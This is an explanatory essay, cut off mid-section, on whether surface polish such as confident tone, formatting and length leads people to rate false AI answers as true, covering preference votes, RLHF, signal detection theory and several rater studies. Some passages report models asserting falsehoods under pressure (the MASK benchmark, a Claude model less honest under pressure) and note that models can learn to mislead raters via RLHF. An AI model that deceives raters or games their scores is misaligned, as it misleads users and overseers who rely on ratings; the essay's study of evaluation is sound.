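# Surface polish as a misleading cue when people judge the truthfulness of AI answers

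## How people rate AI answers for truth, and what can go wrong

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude write fluent prose whether or not the content is right. To find out how good their answers are, developers and researchers ask people to score the answers. These raters may be crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), ordinary users, or experts such as programmers and doctors. Developers use the scores to train new models and to test models before release, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. People who use the scores in these ways treat a high rating as a sign that an answer is good, and often that it is true.

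Raters may judge an answer's truth by how it reads, because noticing that it is clear, confident and well laid out takes far less effort than checking a date or a dosage. Researchers disagree about how large this effect is and whether relying on these cues is a mistake.

### Rating formats and their uses

The simplest format is a choice between two answers. On Arena, a public website for comparing models, a user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names only after the vote. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each contestant a strength *r* and puts the chance that A beats B at

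$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and a model that is ahead by 1 wins about 73% of the time.

Developers use the same format in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward to people's choices and train the model to score well on it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls such choices "the proxy signal we use to tune our models". The practice is current. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowdworkers.

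Some researchers ask annotators to ignore style. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) hides which model wrote which answer, shuffles the labels A and B for every pair, and tells annotators that headings, bullet lists and bold type "should not influence your assessment". It is unclear whether people can follow such an instruction. Unintended factors do affect votes. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a correction for one batch of votes in which users had favoured whichever model was shown on the left.

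Asking raters to choose between two answers has a more basic limit as a way to judge truth. The vote records which answer the rater liked better, so one can win even when both are false.

An overall score, typically from 1 to 5, has a similar problem, since nobody can tell from a 4 what the rater cared about. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave the same answers to two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusal lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less, so the overall score was clearly a poor substitute for a truth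 score. The exact weights may well have changed since, because the study used 2023 models writing summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

Raters can instead be asked directly, with a yes/no mark, whether an answer contains a factual error, but other flaws in the answer can still affect these marks. Hosking and colleagues tested this by mixing in answers that the same model had written for a different request. These answers were off topic but no more likely to be false, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked them as factually wrong more often, so the answers' irrelevance had affected judgments of their accuracy. Good impressions presumably carry over in the same way, though this test did not show it. Raters also agreed with each other less about factual errors than about anything else they marked. Their agreement was 0.64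 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 for refusals.

Claim-by-claim checking, in which someone breaks an answer into single statements and checks each one, takes the most work of any format. Companies now leave most of this work to AI. For one test in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a model listed the factual claims in each answer, then searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. To test a similar grader, used on typical ChatGPT requests, OpenAI had people check claims too, and they agreed with the grader's verdicts on 75% of them. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had.

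People do not agree much better with each other. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students independently labelled 200 single claims and agreed on 73% of them. A single claim has no headings or layout, so polish can hardly explain the disagreement, which instead reflects how hard facts are to check.

Error rates also depend on whether one counts false claims or answers containing any error. An answer with nineteen true statements and one false one has a 5% error rate by the first measure and fails by the second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the second, stricter measure on conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes.

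### Truthfulness, honesty and preference

Suppose someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and a model answers, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887." The answer is false, because construction began in 1887 and the tower opened in 1889. Truthfulness depends only on whether an answer matches the facts.

Honesty depends on what the model holds to be true and how sure it is. If the correct year is 1889, a model that answers 1887 even when asked neutrally has made an honest mistake. But if it answers 1889 to a neutral question and writes 1887 only because a client wants that date in a brochure, it is being dishonest. A model could even be truthful and dishonest at once, if it held that the year was 1887 but wrote 1889 to please a user who seemed to expect it.

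Preference is different again, since a rater might like the sentence for being short or dislike it for being curt, without thinking about the date.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests models' honesty separately from their truthfulness. The researchers first gave a model a reason to assert something false. They then asked it about the same fact several times without pressure, to establish what it believed, and compared that belief with its assertion. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Similarly, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, although it scored higher on factual questions than every other Claude model except Mythos 5.

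A person who rates a single answer sees only the sentence about 1887, not what the model would have written if asked neutrally. So the rater can judge the answer's truthfulness, with effort, but needs evidence from outside the answer to judge the model's honesty.

In practice, the distinctions are often lost in a single score. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists honesty with helpfulness, tone, format, length and taste as things that a reward model compresses into one number.

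### Surface polish

Surface polish means an answer's fluency, tone, length, formatting and number of citations, all of which can change while its factual claims stay the same. Here are plain and polished versions of the Eiffel Tower answer.

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887.

> **Opening year of the Eiffel Tower**
>
> The Eiffel Tower opened in **1887**. There is no doubt about this date.

The second version makes the same false claim about the tower, but adds a heading, bold type, a firm tone and several times as many words. A rater judging truth should reject both. If raters accept the second more often than the first, polish has influenced their ratings.

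Tone only partly belongs on the list, because it can make an answer dishonest even though it doesn't affect whether the answer is true. Writing "there is no doubt" doesn't change when the tower opened. But a model that is only 60% sure of 1887 misrepresents its confidence when it writes this, and would do so even if 1887 were right.

Length is also hard to separate from content, because longer answers outside the laboratory usually contain more claims. OpenAI's HealthBench marks answers to health questions against a checklist, and longer answers can meet more of the criteria. They may deserve the higher score if the extra text is useful, but a developer could also pad answers to raise the score. OpenAI therefore adjusts for length, deducting 1.47 points (out of 100) for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 on the version of the test for clinicians. This is reasonable, but the deduction is the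 same whether the extra text is padding or useful information. To isolate the effect of polish, an experiment has to keep the claims the same and change only the style.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) provides a baseline for how well people judge facts when style is similar. It used pairs of long answers that differed in their facts and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Three annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie. When they did choose, they picked the more factual answer about 77% of the time. Differences in polish can explain few of the remaining errors, so any mistakes that polish causes would add to them.

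### Two routes to a false "correct"

A rater who judges answers one at a time can go wrong by rejecting a true answer or by accepting a false one. The false-accept rate is the share of false answers that raters mark as correct. (Some papers, such as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, call it the false positive rate.)

A high false-accept rate can have two causes, which psychologists separate with signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception. The theory assumes that every answer gives the rater some feeling of how true it is. True answers usually feel truer than false ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the groups are, and so how well the rater tells true from false. The decision threshold is how true an answer must feel before the rater calls it correct. A rater may accept many false answers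 because they feel like true ones, which is poor sensitivity, or because the threshold is so low that the rater calls almost every answer correct.

Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, give the standard formulas. Let *H* be the share of true items that a person accepts and *F* the share of false items. Then sensitivity *d′* and threshold *c* are

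$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A *d′* of zero means guessing. A negative *c* means a lean towards "correct".

Polish might lower raters' threshold for judging an answer true, so that they more readily accept any polished answer, whether it is true or false. Or it might reduce their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell true answers from false ones, by making false answers seem as credible as true ones.

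Take 100 answers from one model, of which 80 are true and 20 false. Raters accept 90% of the true ones (72) and 50% of the false ones (10), so they accept 82 in total. Now the developer polishes the answers without changing a single claim. Raters still accept 72 of the true answers, but they now accept 80% of the false ones, which makes 16. The total rises from 82 to 88. On paper the model has become more truthful, and nothing in it is any truer than before. (Someone who knew both acceptance rates could correct the score, but the total alone gives no hint that it needs correcting.)

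In this example, both the threshold and sensitivity have changed. The table shows the effect of each change alone. In the "threshold only" row, the threshold shifts enough to bring the false-accept rate to the same 80%, and in the "sensitivity only" row, sensitivity falls by as much as in the example.

| Effect of polish | True accepted (of 80) | False accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | *d′* | *c* |
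|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 10 | 82 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| The example: only false answers gain | 72 | 16 | 88 | 0.44 | −1.06 |
| Threshold only | 79 | 16 | 95 | 1.28 | −1.48 |
| Sensitivity only | 64 | 13 | 78 | 0.44 | −0.64 |

(The bottom row is a little out because of rounding.)

A lower threshold inflates the score most, to 95. A loss of sensitivity alone makes the model look slightly worse, because raters then reject true answers as well. So leaderboard scores that rise with polish suggest that raters' thresholds have dropped, whether or not their sensitivity has changed.

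The two problems also need different remedies. Telling raters to be stricter could in principle correct the threshold if that is all that has moved. But if raters have lost sensitivity, being stricter only makes them accept fewer false answers while rejecting more true ones, so they need better evidence or more time.

Overall accuracy can hide a large rise in the number of false answers that raters accept. Before the polish, raters judge 82 answers correctly (72 true accepted, 10 false rejected). With the lower threshold, they judge 83 correctly, because they accept seven more true answers and six more false ones. Their false-accept rate, however, rises from 50% to 80%.

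*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in AI models. Fourteen models judged answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation attached. Adding a plain explanation raised their average acceptance of wrong answers from about 58% to 70%, and of right answers from about 77% to 87%. Their threshold for accepting an answer dropped, with no clear change in average sensitivity (the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones), and overall accuracy fell by less than two points. This shows that the threshold can shift with little change in sensitivity, but people may not behave like the models, and an explanation isn't strictly surface polish because it adds claims of its own.

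Puebla and colleagues found the opposite pattern for a different kind of influence. They had 634 people, mostly students at Chilean universities, judge true and false headlines about COVID-19. The people who believed more false headlines, such as those with more pseudoscientific beliefs, were mainly worse at telling true from false. Their thresholds for calling a headline true differed only a little. Researchers studying polish therefore can't assume either mechanism, and have to report acceptance of true and false answers separately to show which one is at work.

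A low threshold is not always an error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same theory to people checking AI work, treats the best threshold as depending on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Someone settling a pub quiz can reasonably accept answers with little checking, but a reviewer deciding whether a medical model is fit for release can't. If polish sways both of them equally, it does far more harm in the second case.

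There are three broad views of what this means for human ratings. The first is that raters mistake polish for accuracy, and so reward well-written answers that are wrong. The second is that style is a legitimate part of quality, which readers are entitled to value and statisticians can measure separately. The third is that the rating procedure is at fault. Forensic scientists reached a similar conclusion about their own field, where examiners made errors because laboratories let them see information they did not need.

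## The view that raters mistake polish for accuracy

Judging people by their manner often works, because careful writers have often checked their facts and people who sound sure often have grounds for it. On this view, raters judge language models the same way, and so accept false answers that they would have questioned if the wording had been less polished. The habit fails with models because a model can write a clear, confident paragraph about something false as easily as about something true.

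### Processing fluency

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily people take in information. The theory is that readers notice this ease but not its cause, and treat the ease as a sign that the information is true.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. The statements appeared on a white background, some in colours that stood out (blue and red) and others in colours that were harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often. Colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so ease of reading seems to have made the difference.

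The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process, and has an effect nearly four times as large (0.49). But the repetition effect can vanish when experimenters tell people to concentrate on accuracy, which raters judging truth should already be doing.

The colour effect may not be real. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies with statements in high and low contrast. High contrast made the statements easier to read, as shown by faster reading times, but people were no more likely to judge them true. After combining these results with earlier experiments, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

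This weakens the case that formatting in particular makes answers seem more accurate. Bold type and a clean layout are probably the features of an AI answer most similar to a readable text colour, and the evidence that such ease of reading makes text feel truer is now mixed. Wording may be different. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, includes an experiment in which people judged rhymed aphorisms more accurate than unrhymed ones. Few AI answers rhyme, but rhyme is more like good prose than colour is, because it affects how a sentence sounds.

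Fluency would also do little to decide which of two models wins a vote, because nearly all current models write easy prose and their answers will seldom differ much in this respect. If fluency matters, it should mostly make raters more willing to accept AI answers in general.

### Confidence and the cost of checking

The evidence on confident tone is stronger. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated: roughly 70% of the stocks this adviser called 70% likely to rise did so. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates.

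In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. The adviser's confidence also made them think the adviser knew more, and in the third experiment it raised their estimate of how many stocks the adviser had called correctly. So the students took the confident manner as evidence of accuracy rather than merely enjoying it. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic.

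How much people mistake polish for accuracy depends on whether they can find out who was right. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser who was, on average, either 95% or 30% sure. For the first five photographs, participants learned the true weight after each guess. With this feedback, confidence backfired for the inaccurate advisers, whom participants rated as having little credibility.

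In a second experiment, where feedback on the adviser's accuracy was either unavailable or costly, confident advisers kept their influence whether or not they were right. People were less interested in buying an adviser's track record when the adviser sounded more confident. Confidence therefore made wrong advice persuasive and discouraged people from making the check that would have exposed it.

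Rating AI answers is much more like the second experiment, because nobody tells raters afterwards which answers were true, and looking them up takes time. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters earned £0.60 for checking two answers for errors, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The median rater made over £13 an hour, so spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time the rater had to read the request and both answers, and check each answer for at least seven kinds of error. Looking up even one obscure claim could take most of that time.

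Raters also risk little by skipping the search. An employer could catch them only by already knowing the right answer, and would then have little need for the rating. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* described research on service workers who similarly used AI-generated content without validating it, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

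Some people distrust a confident adviser. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people a short test of whether they stop to question an intuitive answer. Those with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, and thought moderately confident forecasters more expert. The effect disappeared when the context suggested that the outcome was fairly certain. People who would distrust a confident stock forecast may therefore accept a confident AI answer to a question an expert could know the answer to, such as when the Eiffel Tower opened. This is an extrapolation, because Palmeira and Heath studied financial advice, product performance and sports.

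### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues looked for the same tendencies in ratings of AI answers. In the first part of their study, described earlier, they found that factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. That part used 900 outputs, some of them human-written reference texts and the rest answers from four models. The researchers estimated the weight of each kind of error with a lasso regression, which sets the weakest effects to zero. Six of the ten kinds kept some weight, and the other four were so rare (under 1% of outputs) that the regression could hardly have detected their effect.

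Inattention is unlikely to explain why factual errors had so little weight in the ratings. Raters scored the planted off-topic answers below the answers beside them more than 97% of the time. They may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and not minded much, and the regression can't distinguish between these possibilities. It may also underestimate how much factual errors mattered, because crowdworkers marked them fairly unreliably, and noisy marks make an effect look smaller than it is.

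The second part dealt with tone. The researchers collected 1,500 new outputs and varied their style with hidden instructions. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another told it to be cautious and uncertain, and two more asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked the errors. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the models made, the researchers also annotated 300 examples themselves and used their marks to estimate the true rate. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error.

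| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive tone | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

When answers differed in tone, crowdworkers ranked them by number of errors in exactly the reverse of the authors' order. They found the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the authors found the most. Even if every error crowdworkers marked was real, they missed about nine in ten of the errors in assertive answers, 79% in answers without a style instruction, and 43% in cautious answers. These figures are minimum false-accept rates, and they assume that the authors' sample was typical of the rest.

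Complex language had no such effect. The researchers had expected that long words and technical terms might make a writer seem knowledgeable, but the crowdworkers' error rate hardly changed between simple and complex answers. The study therefore supports a narrow claim about assertiveness, not the broad claim that any impressive style will hide errors.

Even the narrower claim has problems. The "experts" were the authors, who had a hypothesis about what they would find. Their 300 examples included only about 60 for each style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly eight answers.

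The instructions also changed what the answers contained. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model under the cautious instruction produced a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of the subject, then explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Crowdworkers marked 14.6% of the cautious answers as irrelevant or off topic, compared with 3.9% of the assertive ones. The same study had shown that raters wrongly mark off-topic answers as factually incorrect, so tone may not explain some of the extra errors they marked in cautious answers. Some later experiments avoid this problem by keeping the claims fixed.

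Hosking and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.68) between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall score, but they acknowledge that it is hard to interpret. Good answers may come across as assertive because they are good. The wording adds to the difficulty, because raters had to say how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a persuasive answer is almost by definition a good one. If assertiveness does raise scores by itself, RLHF training on those scores could make models more assertive.

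### Answers with planted errors

The errors in that study were mistakes the models happened to make. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors, so they knew which answers were false. They had GPT-4 write several kinds of answer to each of 40 questions that needed no special expertise. Some answers were correct, some contained minor factual errors (such as invented names or wrong numbers), and some contained major ones. Others were factually correct but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50.

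The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga.

On Amazon's crowdwork site, 377 people compared the answers in pairs and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Twenty "experts" judged a sample of 200 comparisons. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were more expert in reading English than in the subjects of the questions. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo works like the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, and a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven.

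| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Correct, grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

(All but the last row are for the longer versions.)

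Among the crowd, a correct answer would be expected to beat one with several major errors only 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. An answer with major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time. The experts, however, would choose the correct answer over the one with major errors about 83% of the time, though they hardly penalised a single minor error. The expert figures are rough because some kinds of answer came up in only 28 of their comparisons.

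The crowd's ratings only partly fit the claim that style beats substance, which people often cite this study to support. The crowd rated answers with major errors (1025) almost the same as correct answers with bad grammar (1015). If polish had won them over, they should have strongly preferred the smooth but false answers. They seem to have been fairly indifferent to both facts and grammar. Their agreement with the experts was 0.08, where 0 is the level expected by chance, which also suggests that many of them were not reading closely.

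Length is the exception. Cutting a correct answer from 100 words to 50 lowered its score from crowd raters by 121 points, nearly twice as much as adding several major errors did. But a shorter answer usually contains less information, so the drop isn't purely a preference for polish either.

Wu and Aji asked separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language, but this did not help the crowd judge accuracy. Crowd raters gave short correct answers an accuracy rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors 955. They could not or did not check accuracy even when asked about it alone, so the problem was not simply that a single score mixed accuracy with other qualities.

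### Liking a false answer and believing it

A rater who votes for a false answer may believe it, or may know or suspect that it is false and prefer it anyway. The view that raters mistake polish for accuracy applies only to those who believe the answer. A rater who knowingly prefers a pleasant falsehood hasn't made that mistake, although a developer who reads the vote as a sign of truth has.

*Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) measured which responses people liked, in four experiments with 300 people in total. In one, participants saw two ChatGPT responses to a question about an event too recent to be in the model's training data. One response included a warning that ChatGPT might not have the answer, and the other confidently gave false information. The instructions explained this difference and asked participants which response they preferred. They chose the false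 one in 69.6% of 355 comparisons.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 80 new people, this time giving them a reason to care about truth. After choosing, participants had to judge whether a sentence from the response was true or false, and they had to wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They still chose the falsehood 68% of the time.

In the other two experiments, participants chose between an ordinary response and a version that bolded and underlined true statements and crossed out false ones. About 60% preferred the ordinary version, but this fell to 51% when they had to judge a sentence afterwards. Several said the marked version made checking easier but the ordinary one looked neater.

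These results are easy to overinterpret. The same participants rated the importance of accurate information highly (4.1 out of 5 in the first experiment on admitting ignorance, and 4.8 in the one with the waiting penalty). Perhaps, as Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues believe, they don't live up to their principles. But some participants may have judged which text looked more like an answer, since an admission of ignorance gives the reader nothing to use.

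The paper's breakdown by gender for the first of these two experiments probably has its labels swapped. It shows about 70% preferring the admission of ignorance, but the main text, the statistical test and a later comparison all give the opposite result. The statistical tests also exaggerate the certainty by treating each person's five choices as independent, though even a 70% majority of the 71 people in that experiment would be unlikely to arise by chance.

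If the finding holds, it's a serious problem for preference votes. Better fact-checking wouldn't solve it, because these participants already knew which response was false. A developer who wants truthful answers would have to ask raters a different question or give less weight to their preferences.

The most direct evidence about belief comes from medicine. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians graded the accuracy of each AI answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the researchers used these grades to class 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They then ran three experiments, each with 100 members of the public.

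In the main experiment, participants read ten questions, each with a reply from a doctor or from the AI, without knowing which. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' replies. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their likelihood of following the advice at 4.00 for accurate AI answers, 3.85 for inaccurate ones and 3.68 for doctors' replies, with no significant difference between the three.

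In signal detection theory, acceptance rates of 95% and 87% correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.5 and a threshold of about −1.4. Participants could barely tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones and were ready to accept nearly any answer. Their low threshold explains much of why they accepted bad advice so often.

The comparison with doctors, which the press and the paper itself emphasized, is the weaker part of the study. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that the doctors were writing voluntarily on a forum and probably weren't trying to give their best answers. Some of their replies are full of typing errors. Participants also found the doctors' replies harder to understand than the AI's, although all the replies were similar in length and had similar scores on a standard readability measure.

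Comparing the AI's accurate and inaccurate answers is fairer, because the same model wrote both in much the same style. But the "low accuracy" group includes answers that the physicians merely had doubts about, since an answer got that label if one physician graded it "yes" and the other three "maybe".

The physicians may also have been too harsh. They knew that they were grading AI answers, and an additional experiment by Shekar and colleagues suggests that this matters. Physicians who knew the source of each answer rated the AI's accuracy well below the doctors', whereas another six physicians, who didn't know, rated the two about equally. So the public may have been right about some of the answers that the researchers counted as inaccurate. (Knowing the source had less effect on the public. A label naming a doctor as the author made people trust accurate AI answers more, but did little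 for inaccurate ones.)

The experiment did not vary how polished the answers were. The public accepted most of the inaccurate answers, all of which were in GPT-3's usual clear prose, and it is unknown whether people would have rejected them if the writing had been worse. Participants had no medical training and were only imagining themselves as patients, so perhaps they would have accepted badly written answers just as readily. They also accepted 81% of the doctors' untidy replies, which hints that they would have.

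Among these studies, the second part of Hosking and colleagues' work comes closest to showing that raters believe false answers more often because of how a model writes them, which the first view requires. It varied the tone of the answers and used raters' marks for factual errors to measure belief. The other experiments show that raters often miss errors or don't mind them, but don't establish whether polish plays a role.

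All four also used models released in 2023 or earlier. (Wu and Aji presented their study at a conference in January 2025, but its answers date from 2023.) The error rates are therefore out of date, though people's habits may have changed less. Better models could change the result in either direction. They would give fewer false answers for raters to accept by mistake, but the remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot, and raters who rarely find an error have less reason to look for one. Axios raises this possibility and quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein, who calls language models "plausibility engines" rather than "truth engines". If he is right, the share of false answers that raters accept could rise even as the number of false answers falls.

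## The view that style is part of quality and can be measured separately

A well-organised answer is quicker to read and harder to misunderstand, so a person who prefers it to a rambling answer with the same content isn't making a mistake. LMSYS, the research group that started Arena (then called Chatbot Arena), took this view in its 2024 blog post *Does style matter?*, writing that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". LMSYS also proposed a way to estimate how much of a model's score came from style.

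If style is part of quality, people can reasonably consider it when voting for the better answer, but not when judging which answer is true. Clear layout even makes some false answers worse, since a wrong dosage is easier to follow in a tidy list.

The defence also assumes that the style people vote for is the style that helps them. The blogger Sean Goedecke doubts this, arguing that polish may mislead someone who asks a question only to compare two answers, but that someone trying to fix a program will choose whichever model helps them fix it fastest. If he is right, votes overstate how much people value polish in ordinary use.

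### Polish as evidence of truth

A bolder defence is that polish is evidence of truth, or at least used to be. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argued this for processing fluency. They borrowed a standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable. For Reber and Unkelbach, that means it gives right answers more often than chance. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a fluent statement is true is

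$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{fluent})=\frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true})+P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{false})\,P(\text{false})}$$

Reber and Unkelbach focused on fluency that comes from repetition, and counted only statements that a person has encountered before. Repetition makes a statement easier to process whether or not it is true, so they set *P*(fluent | true) equal to *P*(fluent | false). These terms then cancel, and the probability that a fluent statement is true equals *P*(true). A fluent statement is therefore more likely to be true than false as long as most of the statements people encounter are true.

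They thought people were likely to come across the true version of a fact more often than any particular false one, because speakers mostly say what they believe and a fact has one true version but many possible false ones. For example, people should come across the Great Pyramid's correct present height more often than any particular wrong figure.

In their example, 90% of the fluent statements are true and people call 60% of them true, roughly the share in an experiment. People are then right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). This beats a coin toss only because most of the statements are true, and someone who called all of them true would be right 90% of the time. Fluency does not help people tell true from false among the statements they have already encountered.

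Unlike Reber and Unkelbach's argument, the more familiar one depends on good writing. It holds that careful and informed authors tend to write well. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They reason that a discovery takes years of refinement, so the ability to describe one precisely is a "(very imperfect) proxy" for the care that went into the work.

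This argument holds only if true answers are polished more often than false ones. Suppose that half of all answers are true, and that 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones are polished. A polished answer then has a 67% chance of being true. If everyone starts writing with a language model, and 95% of the true answers and 95% of the false ones are polished, that chance drops to 50%, the same as if the reader had ignored the writing.

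Polish that takes little effort therefore makes true and false statements equally fluent, which is what Reber and Unkelbach assumed for repetition. A reader may still do well to accept polished answers from a model that is usually right, but would do just as well to accept its plain ones. Polish would not help the reader choose between two answers.

### Scientific papers written with AI

Kusumegi and colleagues found signs of such a change in science. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers that scientists post online without waiting for a journal) from January 2018 to June 2024. To identify authors who had used a language model, they compared the wording of each abstract with human abstracts from before 2023 and with versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. As a proxy for quality, they checked whether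 a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The pattern was the same in all three preprint archives in the study and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Authors who started using AI posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive.

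Psychologists use "fluency" to mean ease of reading, and complex writing is close to the opposite, so these results concern prose that sounds learned rather than fluent prose. They also don't show that AI caused the reversal. Authors with weaker findings may have used AI more, and the detection method probably misses people who edit the AI's text heavily. The data end before reasoning models arrived.

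Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. But they measure quality by reviewers' verdicts, and if the prose had fooled reviewers, papers with more complex AI prose should have received better verdicts. Reviewers may have seen through the prose, or they may have recognised AI writing and disliked it. The study is better evidence that complex prose stopped working as a cue to quality than that anyone kept relying on it.

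People can stop relying on such a cue, at least in the laboratory. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which participants saw statements whose truth was known. For one group, all the easy-to-read statements were false and all the hard-to-read ones were true. When this group judged unfamiliar statements, they called the hard-to-read ones true more often, the reverse of the usual pattern. Raters of AI answers could presumably learn this too, but they seldom find out which answers were true.

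### How style control works

Style control is a statistical adjustment that estimates how much of a model's win rate comes from length and formatting. It builds on the Bradley–Terry formula, which LMSYS fits to the votes as a logistic regression.

Each vote between two models is a "battle". For battle *i*, *X*ᵢ is a list with one number per model: 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. *Y*ᵢ is 1 if the left-hand model wins and 0 if it loses. The models' strengths form a list β, so multiplying *X*ᵢ by β gives the left-hand model's strength minus the right-hand one's. The predicted chance of a win on the left is

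$$P(Y_i=1)=\sigma(X_i^\top\beta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-X_i^\top\beta}}$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula in another form. The regression finds the strengths that make the actual votes least surprising:

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\sigma(X_i^\top\beta),\,Y_i\big),\qquad \ell(p,y)=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The loss ℓ is the penalty for a bad prediction. If the left-hand model wins, the penalty is 0.11 when the formula gave it a 90% chance and 2.30 when the formula gave it 10%. (LMSYS also reweights the battles, because some models appear more often than others.)

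To control for style, LMSYS adds a second list, *Z*ᵢ, with the differences in style between the two answers, and a coefficient γ for each difference:

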